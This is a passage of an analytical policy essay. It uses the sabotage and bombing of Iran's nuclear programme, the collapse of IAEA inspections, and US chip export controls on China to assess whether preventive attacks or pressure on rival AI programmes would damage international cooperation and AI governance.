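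Later sabotage had worse results. The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed its limits. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. That April an explosion at Natanz damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and began enriching uranium to 60% within days. After sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj that June, Iran kept the IAEA from replacing its cameras there for six months.

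Supporters of MAIM hope that covert sabotage will carry less risk of escalation than other attacks. The Iranian record suggests that this depends on relations between the states at the time. In 2010 Iran tolerated the damage and did not restrict inspectors, but by 2021 it responded to sabotage by enriching uranium to higher levels and giving inspectors less access.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after a round of indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva.

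The IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency stopped inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Iran then resumed some cooperation. In September Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, and Iran's foreign minister met in Cairo and agreed procedures for new inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that by mid-November inspectors had visited seven of the 13 facilities unaffected by the bombing, but none of the bombed ones. On 20 November the board asked for detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. After the attacks of February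 2026, inspectors returned to only one site, the Bushehr power plant.

The most serious loss was the agency's ability to track Iran's enriched uranium. When the first attacks began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* reports Grossi's warning that the stockpile could supply as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to check such material about once a month. By November 2026 it had not done so for about 17 months, and it could not locate this uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels.

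The inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. To restore it, they would have to return to the sites and also work out what happened while they were away. In the meantime they have had to rely partly on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

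The bombing also stopped the IAEA from inspecting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to let inspectors see it immediately. The inspectors cancelled the visit when the attacks began. A year later, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's precise location.

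### Who ended the inspections

The European Union told the IAEA's board that inspections had not taken place because Iran had refused access. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, instead blamed the "massive unlawful military attacks" and accused the agency of reversing cause and effect, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*.

Both are partly right. Iran's cooperation had been declining since 2021, and it had for years failed to explain uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites. Bomb damage also cannot explain why Iran kept inspectors out of facilities that had not been bombed. But the near-daily inspections ended on the day of the first attack, and the visits that resumed in 2025 ended with the war of 2026. Without the attacks, Iran would probably have kept cooperating grudgingly, and the agency would have kept a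 fairly good idea of where the uranium was.

In early November 2026, Iran defended its refusal on legal grounds, arguing that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Grossi maintains that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend the safeguards agreement. If other states adopted Iran's argument, any country under threat could shut inspectors out, so the argument may eventually damage the non-proliferation regime more than the missing inspections do.

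Iranian officials also say that the agency's work provided cover for the attacks. In Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, notes that the first attacks came less than 24 hours after the board's finding of June 2025. The agency also issued a quarterly report on Iran (2026) the day before the second war. The timing does not show that inspectors helped plan the attacks, and preparations for operations of this size must have started much earlier. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors may still notice the pattern.

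The United States added to the suspicion in November by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the offer might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to assure Tehran that inspectors would protect confidential information. Inspectors in AI data centres would face the same suspicion from a state that had recently lost a data centre to a foreign attack.

### Iran's place in the treaty

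As of November 2026 Iran had not left the NPT, although some of its legislators had introduced an urgent bill to do so in the spring. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the parliament's security committee, as saying that the treaty "has brought us no benefit", because it had not protected Iran from attack. Supporters of withdrawal submitted a bill to the parliament's presiding board in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November a senior member of parliament was still calling withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

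The government has good reasons to threaten withdrawal without carrying it out. Leaving would look like a decision to build a bomb and might bring another attack, while the threat gives Iran something to bargain with. Rezaei himself said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged. Iran's continued membership is therefore some evidence that the treaty still influences its decisions, but weak evidence of cooperation, since Iran is not currently carrying out most of its safeguards obligations.

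The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 failed to agree a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that a major reason was the line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

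The conference was already likely to fail, and the Iran war made failure more likely. The two previous conferences had also failed, in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. In 2026, the five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to both the war and those powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Members still agreed to meet again in 2031.

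### How much the attacks delayed Iran

Donald Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. Eight months later he went to war again, and he has long insisted that the purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2025 strikes had solved the nuclear problem, although the second war had other aims, including a change of government.

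The attacks did a lot of damage. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). That is good evidence of delay at the known plants. But a country that already has 440 kg of highly enriched uranium may need only a small hidden plant to enrich it further for a weapon, and the attacks removed the inspectors who were best placed to find one. The attackers may have delayed the programme by years or by far less, and they are now much less able to tell which.

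In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked an enemy's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so, and tested statistically what made this more likely. They found that states were more inclined to attack when they had fought the other country before, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

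States choose targets that they already distrust, and such countries might have obstructed inspectors anyway. A simple comparison between attacked and unattacked countries would therefore exaggerate the harm that attacks do. Hostility also affects whether others believe a state's claim that a programme is a threat. If hostility helps to decide which programmes a state attacks, observers are right to suspect that the danger of the technology was not the whole reason.

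In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that some attacks had delayed the nuclear programmes they targeted, but doubted that the conditions behind those successes would recur. Reiter had already suggested one reason, that governments learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal their facilities. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. Both studies long predate the attacks on Iran, which were far heavier than any earlier attacks on nuclear programmes, so they are a better guide to how targets adapt than to how much a modern air force can destroy.

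### The regime as a whole

Two norms are at stake in these cases. One forbids attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, and the other bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections. The table assesses both norms using the four indicators of a norm's strength.

| Case | Compliance | Third-party reactions | Acceptance in words | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
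| Osirak | Iraq stayed in the treaty but began a secret weapons programme | Unanimous condemnation of Israel | New IAEA resolutions against attacks | Stronger inspection powers from 1997 |
| Syria | Syria did not rebuild but obstructed inspectors | Near silence about the attack, later censure of Syria | Israel claimed no right to attack at the time | No new protection for nuclear sites |
| Stuxnet | Iran kept enriching and kept admitting inspectors | Little official protest | Neither suspected attacker claimed a right | Wider inspections in 2015, largely for other reasons |
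| Iran, 2025–26 | Two rounds of attacks; Iran still a party but refusing most inspections | Split mostly along political lines | General language against attacks survived, condemnation of these attacks did not | Inspectors confined to one site |

Other states' reactions changed most clearly. In 1981 the United States joined in condemning Israel, a close partner, for attacking Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 2025 it was one of the attackers, and the IAEA's board has since repeatedly censured Iran without condemning the attacks. Najafi, who represents Iran, described the agency's response as "deadly silence" and contrasted it with the resolutions that followed Osirak. He overstated the case, since Grossi told the board on the day of the first attack that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he was right that the votes differed.

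Western governments were also cautious about the second war. The international lawyer Davit Khachatryan notes in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* that Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate without describing the attacks as unlawful, and that Australia's prime minister expressed support. He argues that such responses legitimise attacks based on one state's estimate of what another may later be able to do.

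By contrast, China and Russia joined Iran in condemning the attacks and said the strikes had weakened the authority of international safeguards. They also opposed the board's decision in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, which passed by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because both countries have a veto. When the board last reported Iran, in 2006, both supported the sanctions that the Council went on to impose. The non-proliferation regime has therefore lost the support of two countries whose help it needs to act against Iran, though their relations with Washington had soured for many reasons besides Iran.

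The norm against attacking nuclear sites has therefore probably weakened, while the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons has held up better. No state has left the treaty over the attacks, and Iran still denies wanting a bomb. A defender of the attacks could argue that they even strengthened this second norm by showing what may happen to a country that enriches uranium to 60% without explaining why. Other governments may instead conclude that inspections expose a country without protecting it. Either lesson would take years to show in how governments behave.

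The Iranian case also shows that an attack can harm cooperation even when other governments believe the attacker. Many governments shared the attackers' concern about Iran's uranium, as the votes in Vienna show, but Iran still shut the inspectors out. A target's willingness to cooperate depends on what the attack did to it, whether or not third parties believe the attacker, so an honest and accurate threat claim would not have kept inspectors at Natanz. Premise 4 covers only the damage caused by disbelief and therefore misses this harm.

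### Where the comparison with AI fails

No AI treaty or inspectorate exists, so a strike on a data centre would not end any inspections, and the immediate loss would be smaller than in the nuclear case. But the NPT also limited the damage in Iran's case. Grossi could insist on legal duties that the bombing had not cancelled, and four Western governments could still press Iran to honour them at a meeting in Vienna on 19 November 2026, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. A country whose AI programme was attacked would have no such duties. The lack of a treaty therefore weakens the claim that preventive attacks undermine existing institutions but strengthens the claim that they undermine future ones, especially if the attacker and its target were already discussing inspections.

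AI programmes are also mostly commercial. A strike on one could interrupt services for customers in dozens of countries, which would give more governments a grievance than the destruction of an enrichment plant did. That grievance, and the suspicion that the attacker is helping its own companies, would probably damage cooperation more than attacks on nuclear programmes did. However, a government may be less attached to a company's product than to a nuclear deterrent, and might accept limits more readily after losing it. I would not expect this once the government saw AI as essential to its security, and an attack could well persuade it of that.

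Iraq's turn to a secret programme after Osirak is the obvious warning.

AI materials are harder to measure than nuclear ones. The IAEA could put Iran's most sensitive stockpile at 440.9 kg because uranium can be weighed and its enrichment tested. Inspectors could count chips and record a site's electricity use, but no comparable unit exists for how dangerous a model is. Other governments would therefore have more room to doubt the attacker's claims, which suggests that an attack would do more damage to multilateral governance. An attack would also be less certain to delay the programme, because developers can copy a model's files, which is impossible with enriched uranium. The difference reduces the harm in only one respect, which is that outsiders know less about AI programmes to begin with, so an attack would destroy less knowledge than the bombing of Iran did.

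Finally, the main targets of attacks on AI programmes would be nuclear powers, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but neither country went ahead. An open strike on an American or Chinese AI programme is therefore less likely than the nuclear record alone would suggest, which lowers the expected damage from strikes. If one happened, the damage could be far greater, because Washington and Beijing would have to manage a possible nuclear crisis before they could discuss AI. Covert sabotage between them is more plausible. The best precedents for it are Stuxnet, after which inspections in Iran continued, and the sabotage of 2021, after which Iran restricted them.

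## What export controls have done to AI cooperation

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, which provides four years of direct evidence on how unilateral pressure on a rival's AI development affects cooperation. The two governments have talked about AI several times since then, so the pressure has not made cooperation impossible. It is harder to tell whether they would have agreed on more without the controls.

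### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It planned to refuse most applications. The department said China could use such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks earlier, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies.

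Nvidia responded by selling China slower chips that stayed just within the limits, until the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. In December 2024 the department added the fast memory that AI chips need to the controls. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued a rule to ration advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, shortly before companies had to comply.

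Donald Trump's government has since both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it let them resume. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would review applications to sell China the stronger H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The government takes a quarter of the revenue, an arrangement that CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) discusses. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

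In the latest change, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to ship restricted chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies had been renting such chips in data centres abroad. Companies based in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

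Allies have only partly joined the US export controls. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, introduced their own licensing rules in 2023 without naming China. The Dutch government later tightened its rules. But on a visit to Beijing in 2026, the Dutch foreign minister said that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls and that the US Congress should not pass a bill further restricting sales of the machines, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي* (2026).

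### Why the United States imposed them

The danger of AI itself was rarely the main reason for the export controls. In 2022 the Commerce Department was mostly worried about China's armed forces, and Sullivan about keeping a lead. The justification for the worldwide rule of January 2025 came closest to citing a danger from AI itself. The White House said that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. Those are dangers of misuse, rather than of developers losing control of what they build.

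Commercial reasons have become more prominent under Trump. In July 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the H20 sales by saying that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. In November 2026 Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Waiting until then makes much more sense as a way to stay ahead of China than as a way to keep it from building something dangerous, because a Blackwell chip will do as much computing in 2029 as it does now.

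The aims of preserving an American lead in AI and reducing its dangers can overlap. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their advantage in order to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. On this view, a lead is a kind of protection. But even supporters of the controls think Washington has paid too little attention to the danger itself. In a 2026 CNAS report, Daniel Remler asks policymakers to assess the absolute risks of Chinese AI rather than its position in a race.

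The export controls are therefore a poor test of premise 3. The United States has seldom claimed that Chinese AI was too dangerous to exist, so other governments have had few such claims to disbelieve. The controls are a better test of whether coercion damages cooperation regardless of the reason for the coercion.

### The record of cooperation

| Date | US chip controls | AI cooperation |
|---|---|---|
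| October 2022 | First broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | No US–China talks on AI under way |
| October–November 2023 | Tighter limits on chips | China signs the Bletchley Declaration; Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | No major change | US and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva |
| November–December 2024 | New limits on memory and equipment | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons |
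| July 2025 | H20 sales resume | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | No US–China talks on AI under way |
| May 2026 | No major change | Trump and Xi agree to new talks on AI safety |
| August 2026 | No major change | Reports that Washington wants partners to avoid rival initiatives |
| September 2026 | No major change | First round of the new talks; agreement on a channel for AI incidents |
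| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to five more countries | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI; officials plan a second round |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks after the United States first tightened the controls. The talks that Biden and Xi had agreed to hold took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no further talks of this kind while Biden was in office. But in November 2024 he and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls this precedent.

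Trump and Xi revived the talks in May 2026. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round in September, and Trump and Xi then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026".

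It is unclear whether that exchange took place as planned. Both governments had confirmed a second round for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), but public reporting up to early December does not establish that officials met that day. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. That may count as an exchange, but AI was only one topic in an hour-long meeting between presidents, which is a poor substitute for a working session of officials.

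The results from Shenzhen are also uncertain. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the meeting included this. The Chinese account was more general. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

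### Signs of a split into blocs

The best evidence that the controls divided AI governance comes from China's initiatives. On 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its rules, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Chinese officials can hardly have written it in a day, so they were more likely responding to the 2022 controls than to the new rules.

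In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. In the same speech, he complained of a chip shortage and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Chinese officials present the organisation as an open alternative to rivalry. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that it and China's other initiatives were meant to create a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development" (Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026)). A country barred from buying the best chips has an obvious interest in such a body, as do many countries that can't afford them.

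But China would probably have wanted such an organisation even without the export controls. It has long sought more influence over international institutions, and hosting one in Shanghai would bring prestige. Three days before Li's speech, the White House had also published a plan to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The controls were therefore only one of several reasons for China to build its own organisation.

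The United States has also begun to treat AI partnerships as something like alliances. In August 2026 reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a report that Washington planned to send a letter telling signatories of the US-led AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". The ministry's Lin Jian replied that all countries had the right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). China's organisation is an obvious candidate for such an initiative. It is not clear whether Washington sent the letter.

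If Washington enforced such a condition, it would split AI governance much more directly than the chip controls have. A government can buy American chips and still attend a Chinese conference, but it can't belong to two organisations if one forbids membership of the other. The controls could make the condition harder to resist, since the Commerce Department now decides whether data centres in Malaysia or Brazil get advanced chips. There is no public evidence that the department has used licences to apply this kind of pressure.

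So far the blocs are loose. US allies in Europe and Asia voted with China for the UN scientific panel rather than siding with Washington in opposing it. The Netherlands restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China, yet the Dutch visit to Beijing produced a joint statement in which the two foreign ministers supported international rules for military AI, a role for the UN and more dialogue about export controls. John Gong, an economist in Beijing, thinks Europe is increasingly wary of Washington's unilateral decisions. If he is right, the controls may have strained relations between the US and its allies as much as they strengthened them.

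### Whether pressure kept China talking

China's reactions to other disputes suggest that the controls did limited damage to official dialogue. China cancelled or suspended talks with the United States on military matters, climate change and other subjects after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It has usually answered chip controls with trade measures instead. It opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization in 2022, began requiring licences to export two metals used in chipmaking in 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after a new round of American controls.

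Chinese leaders are evidently willing to stop talking when they are angry enough, but chip controls have not usually made them that angry. The main reason to doubt this is the gap in the AI talks after Geneva. China complained there about American restrictions, among other things, and those restrictions may have made a second meeting seem pointless. But an American election was also approaching, and neither side had got much out of the first meeting.

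The claim that the controls gave China a reason to talk goes further. The strongest evidence for it is the new dialogue's link to trade talks. The first round was part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and the officials in charge of it also negotiate about trade. If the Chinese government wants better chips, it has a reason to cooperate in talks where it may be able to get them.

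The order of events gives less support to the idea that pressure brought China into talks. The toughest rounds of controls, in December 2024 and January 2025, preceded more than a year without formal AI talks. The presidents revived the talks in May 2026, four months after Washington loosened its export policy on the H200 chip. Easing the pressure may have helped more than applying it. There is also no public sign that China has made a concession on AI safety in return for chips, and chips did not come up in either Trump's opening remarks or the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting.

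China also has leverage. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed a truce in which each side suspended some of its restrictions. Whatever drew China into negotiations, fear of losing rare earths gave the United States a strong reason to negotiate.

The controls may also have helped cooperation by making the United States more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve AI discussions. CNAS credits the controls with leaving China short of computing power, so the controls may account for part of that confidence. This would be a fragile basis for cooperation, because Washington might lose interest if China caught up, and Beijing has little reason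 to accept limits on AI that would leave it permanently behind.

Washington also has reasons to talk that have little to do with shared rules. Former officials cited by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* say the talks give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such insight is a normal benefit of diplomacy, but a Chinese official who reads this claim may become more careful about what to disclose.

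### Other explanations

Other disputes and bargains could explain the changes in the AI talks, most obviously those over tariffs. The United States and China raised tariffs to extreme levels in the spring of 2025 and then negotiated them down. Their current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI dialogue may have revived because trade negotiators were meeting regularly anyway. Taiwan also matters, since Xi raised it in Shenzhen and has stopped other talks because of it.

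The thaw also extends well beyond AI. American and Chinese officers met in November 2026 to discuss avoiding accidents at sea, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Because relations are improving on many subjects at once, chip policy is unlikely to be the main cause.

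Domestic politics probably explains more of the American retreat from multilateral bodies than China does. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would be a reason to reject the UN panel even if China made no AI. His officials disagree about chips, and Bessent has publicly expressed frustration with the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some sales. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the current détente, along with the new chip rule and an unfinished tariff deal.

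Diplomacy can also influence export controls. Trump had put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen, and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." If diplomacy affects when Washington tightens its controls, a summit held after a month without new chip limits is weak evidence of how the controls affect summits.

### What the two governments have not agreed

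Counting meetings overstates cooperation. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, that they should talk about AI, and that they should be able to contact each other after an incident. None of this limits what either country may build or lets anyone check what it is building. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit in September ended without a formal AI agreement. Even the incident channel may be of little use, because its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

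The controls may have kept cooperation shallow without stopping it. A government that believes its rival wants to hold it back can still discuss best practices, but it will hesitate to reveal where its chips are. China's reaction to a 2025 proposal in the US Congress is one fairly direct sign of this. Members proposed that advanced chips report their location so that officials could catch smugglers. At the end of July, China's internet regulator cited those calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden means of access.

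Inspectors might one day want to use chips that can prove their location to check compliance with an AI agreement. Such chips could show that a country has no undeclared data centre, without on-site inspections. But the technology first reached China as a way to enforce American export controls, which gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust it.

The controls may also make chips harder to monitor by giving China a stronger reason to produce its own. A few companies make nearly all of the best AI chips, which is why MIRI prefers to draw a red line there. A separate supply chain inside China would be much harder for outsiders to track. China was already trying to become self-sufficient years before 2022, so the controls have at most sped this up. A government considering a future treaty should still count that as a drawback.

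Nobody can measure these losses from the sequence of events, because it involves only one pair of countries, the controls never fully stopped, and there is no similar rivalry without controls to compare it with. Officials may also have said more in private than they announced. Cooperation continued while the controls were in place, which is good evidence against the claim that coercion ends all cooperation. But the record is weak evidence about whether the United States and China would otherwise have agreed on inspections or limits, which matter most for preventing dangerous AI.

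### From trade measures to sabotage and strikes

China's tolerance of chip controls is weak evidence of how it would react to a strike. A state that refuses to sell chips is withholding its own goods, whereas bombing a data centre destroys someone else's property and may kill the people inside. China suspended arms control talks after the 1999 bombing of its embassy and again over arms sales to Taiwan, and an attack on its territory would be far more serious than either.

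Evidence that export controls have harmed cooperation is a better guide to the effects of sabotage than evidence that cooperation has survived them. If export controls have made China suspicious of location checks, sabotage would probably make it more suspicious, since an attacker could use the location data to choose targets. Sabotage would not have this effect while it remained undetected.

Export controls are also easier to bargain over than sabotage or strikes. Washington can approve one type of chip, cap sales, and reverse its decision if talks go badly. A promise to stop sabotaging Chinese laboratories would be harder for China to verify than a delivery of H200s. After a strike, the attacker has even less to offer, because it can pay for a new data centre but can't easily restore lost data or the victim's confidence that it won't attack again.

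The controls were also negotiable partly because Washington did not treat Chinese AI as an intolerable danger. It could allow sales of the H200 in return for a share of the revenue, and discuss AI in the same negotiations as tariffs. A state that sincerely believed a rival's AI programme might kill everyone could not trade its objections for commercial concessions, and if it did, other governments would reasonably stop believing its claims about the threat. A campaign of preventive action would therefore largely lack the flexibility that helped talks survive the chip controls, especially if its leaders believed their own warnings.

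## Whether authorisation and review limit the damage

The United States decided on the chip controls alone, and Israel bombed Osirak without asking the Security Council. Some of the damage in such cases comes from the act itself. Iran would probably have kept inspectors out of its bombed sites even if the Council had approved the bombing. The rest comes from the state judging its own case, because other governments have to take its word about the danger, and any of them can claim the same right later. If most of the damage comes from self-judging, a state could do much less harm to cooperation by getting approval first or accepting a review afterwards.

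After the invasion of Iraq, James Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive War a Useful Tool*, advised against unilateral preventive wars of regime change. But he wanted to keep a more limited and more legitimate form of preventive force available against weapons proliferation and other dangers. The philosopher John Lango doubts that a preventive war waged by one state alone could satisfy just war principles.

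### What Security Council approval tells other states

The United States did not need the UN's help to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and its coalition partners were in some ways a military burden. It still spent almost four months collecting Security Council resolutions before the Council authorised force on 29 November 1990. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs* (international organisations), argues that powerful states seek approval because it gives others information that the states cannot credibly provide themselves.

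A state that goes to the Council gives up some freedom of action, has to bargain, loses time and exposes itself to scrutiny. A government with modest aims can accept these drawbacks, but one that secretly wants to dominate a region would find that much harder. Foreign leaders can therefore infer that a state willing to go to the Council probably has limited aims.

Few foreign voters can assess a distant threat themselves. Thompson argues that the Council's approval gives them a second opinion from a body whose members have diverse interests. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Support from a coalition of volunteers is much less informative, since its members joined because they already agreed.

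The political results in 1991 were good. Almost forty countries sent personnel, and Japan and Germany, which were reluctant to fight, paid billions of dollars towards the war. By contrast, an American official told Thompson that the unilateral bombing of a chemical plant in Sudan in 1998 had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". The United States said the plant made an ingredient of nerve gas. Sudan said it made medicines and asked for a UN investigation, which the United States opposed.

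But Iraq had openly annexed a neighbour, while the claim about the Sudanese plant rested on secret intelligence. The Gulf War might have attracted more support than the strike on the plant even without a vote. It is therefore better evidence that governments value approval than that approval would persuade them to accept a doubtful claim about a threat.

Thompson's argument also weakens when time is short. A state that wants to cripple a competitor will avoid the Council because it doesn't want limits, but so will a state that sincerely expects a rival to lose control of an AI next month, because the Council would take too long. Observers could therefore infer less about a state's motives from a refusal to wait than they could in 1990, although they would still learn something if it did wait.

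Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, thinks governments and citizens look to the Council for political reassurance about what will follow a use of force, and doubts that they look to it for an independent judgement. The Council's decisions reflect a bargain among powerful states about which uses of force they will tolerate and which they will resist together. A smaller country can infer from the Council's approval that the other great powers are unlikely to cause trouble over the war, whether or not the attacker's reasons are good.

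If Thompson is right, approval of a strike on an AI programme should make other governments more confident about the attacker's aims and their voters more willing to believe its claim that the programme is a threat. On Voeten's account, approval might leave everyone as doubtful about the threat as before but still protect cooperation, because the states most able to retaliate have agreed not to. If China consented to an American strike on a third country's data centre, the strike might do little harm to US–China talks even if nobody in either government thought the programme very dangerous. The third country would be right to feel that its rivals had traded away its interests.

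If a state asks the Council for authorisation, meets a veto and attacks anyway, Thompson's account implies that it might get some credit for accepting delay and scrutiny, though it has rejected the most important constraint. On Voeten's account, the veto signals that powerful states intend to resist the attack, which could leave the attacker worse off than if it had never asked. Governments seem to avoid recorded refusals. NATO did not put a resolution authorising the Kosovo bombing to a vote, and in March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain withdrew their last draft on Iraq when they could not get it through. This fits Voeten's account slightly better, but a government may also withdraw a draft that would fail just to avoid embarrassment.

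### What surveys show about endorsement

In public opinion experiments, researchers can vary the endorsement while keeping the war the same, which they can't do with historical cases. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) combines survey data with an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. Endorsement by an international institution raised support for using force among Americans who valued that institution and among those who lacked confidence in the president.

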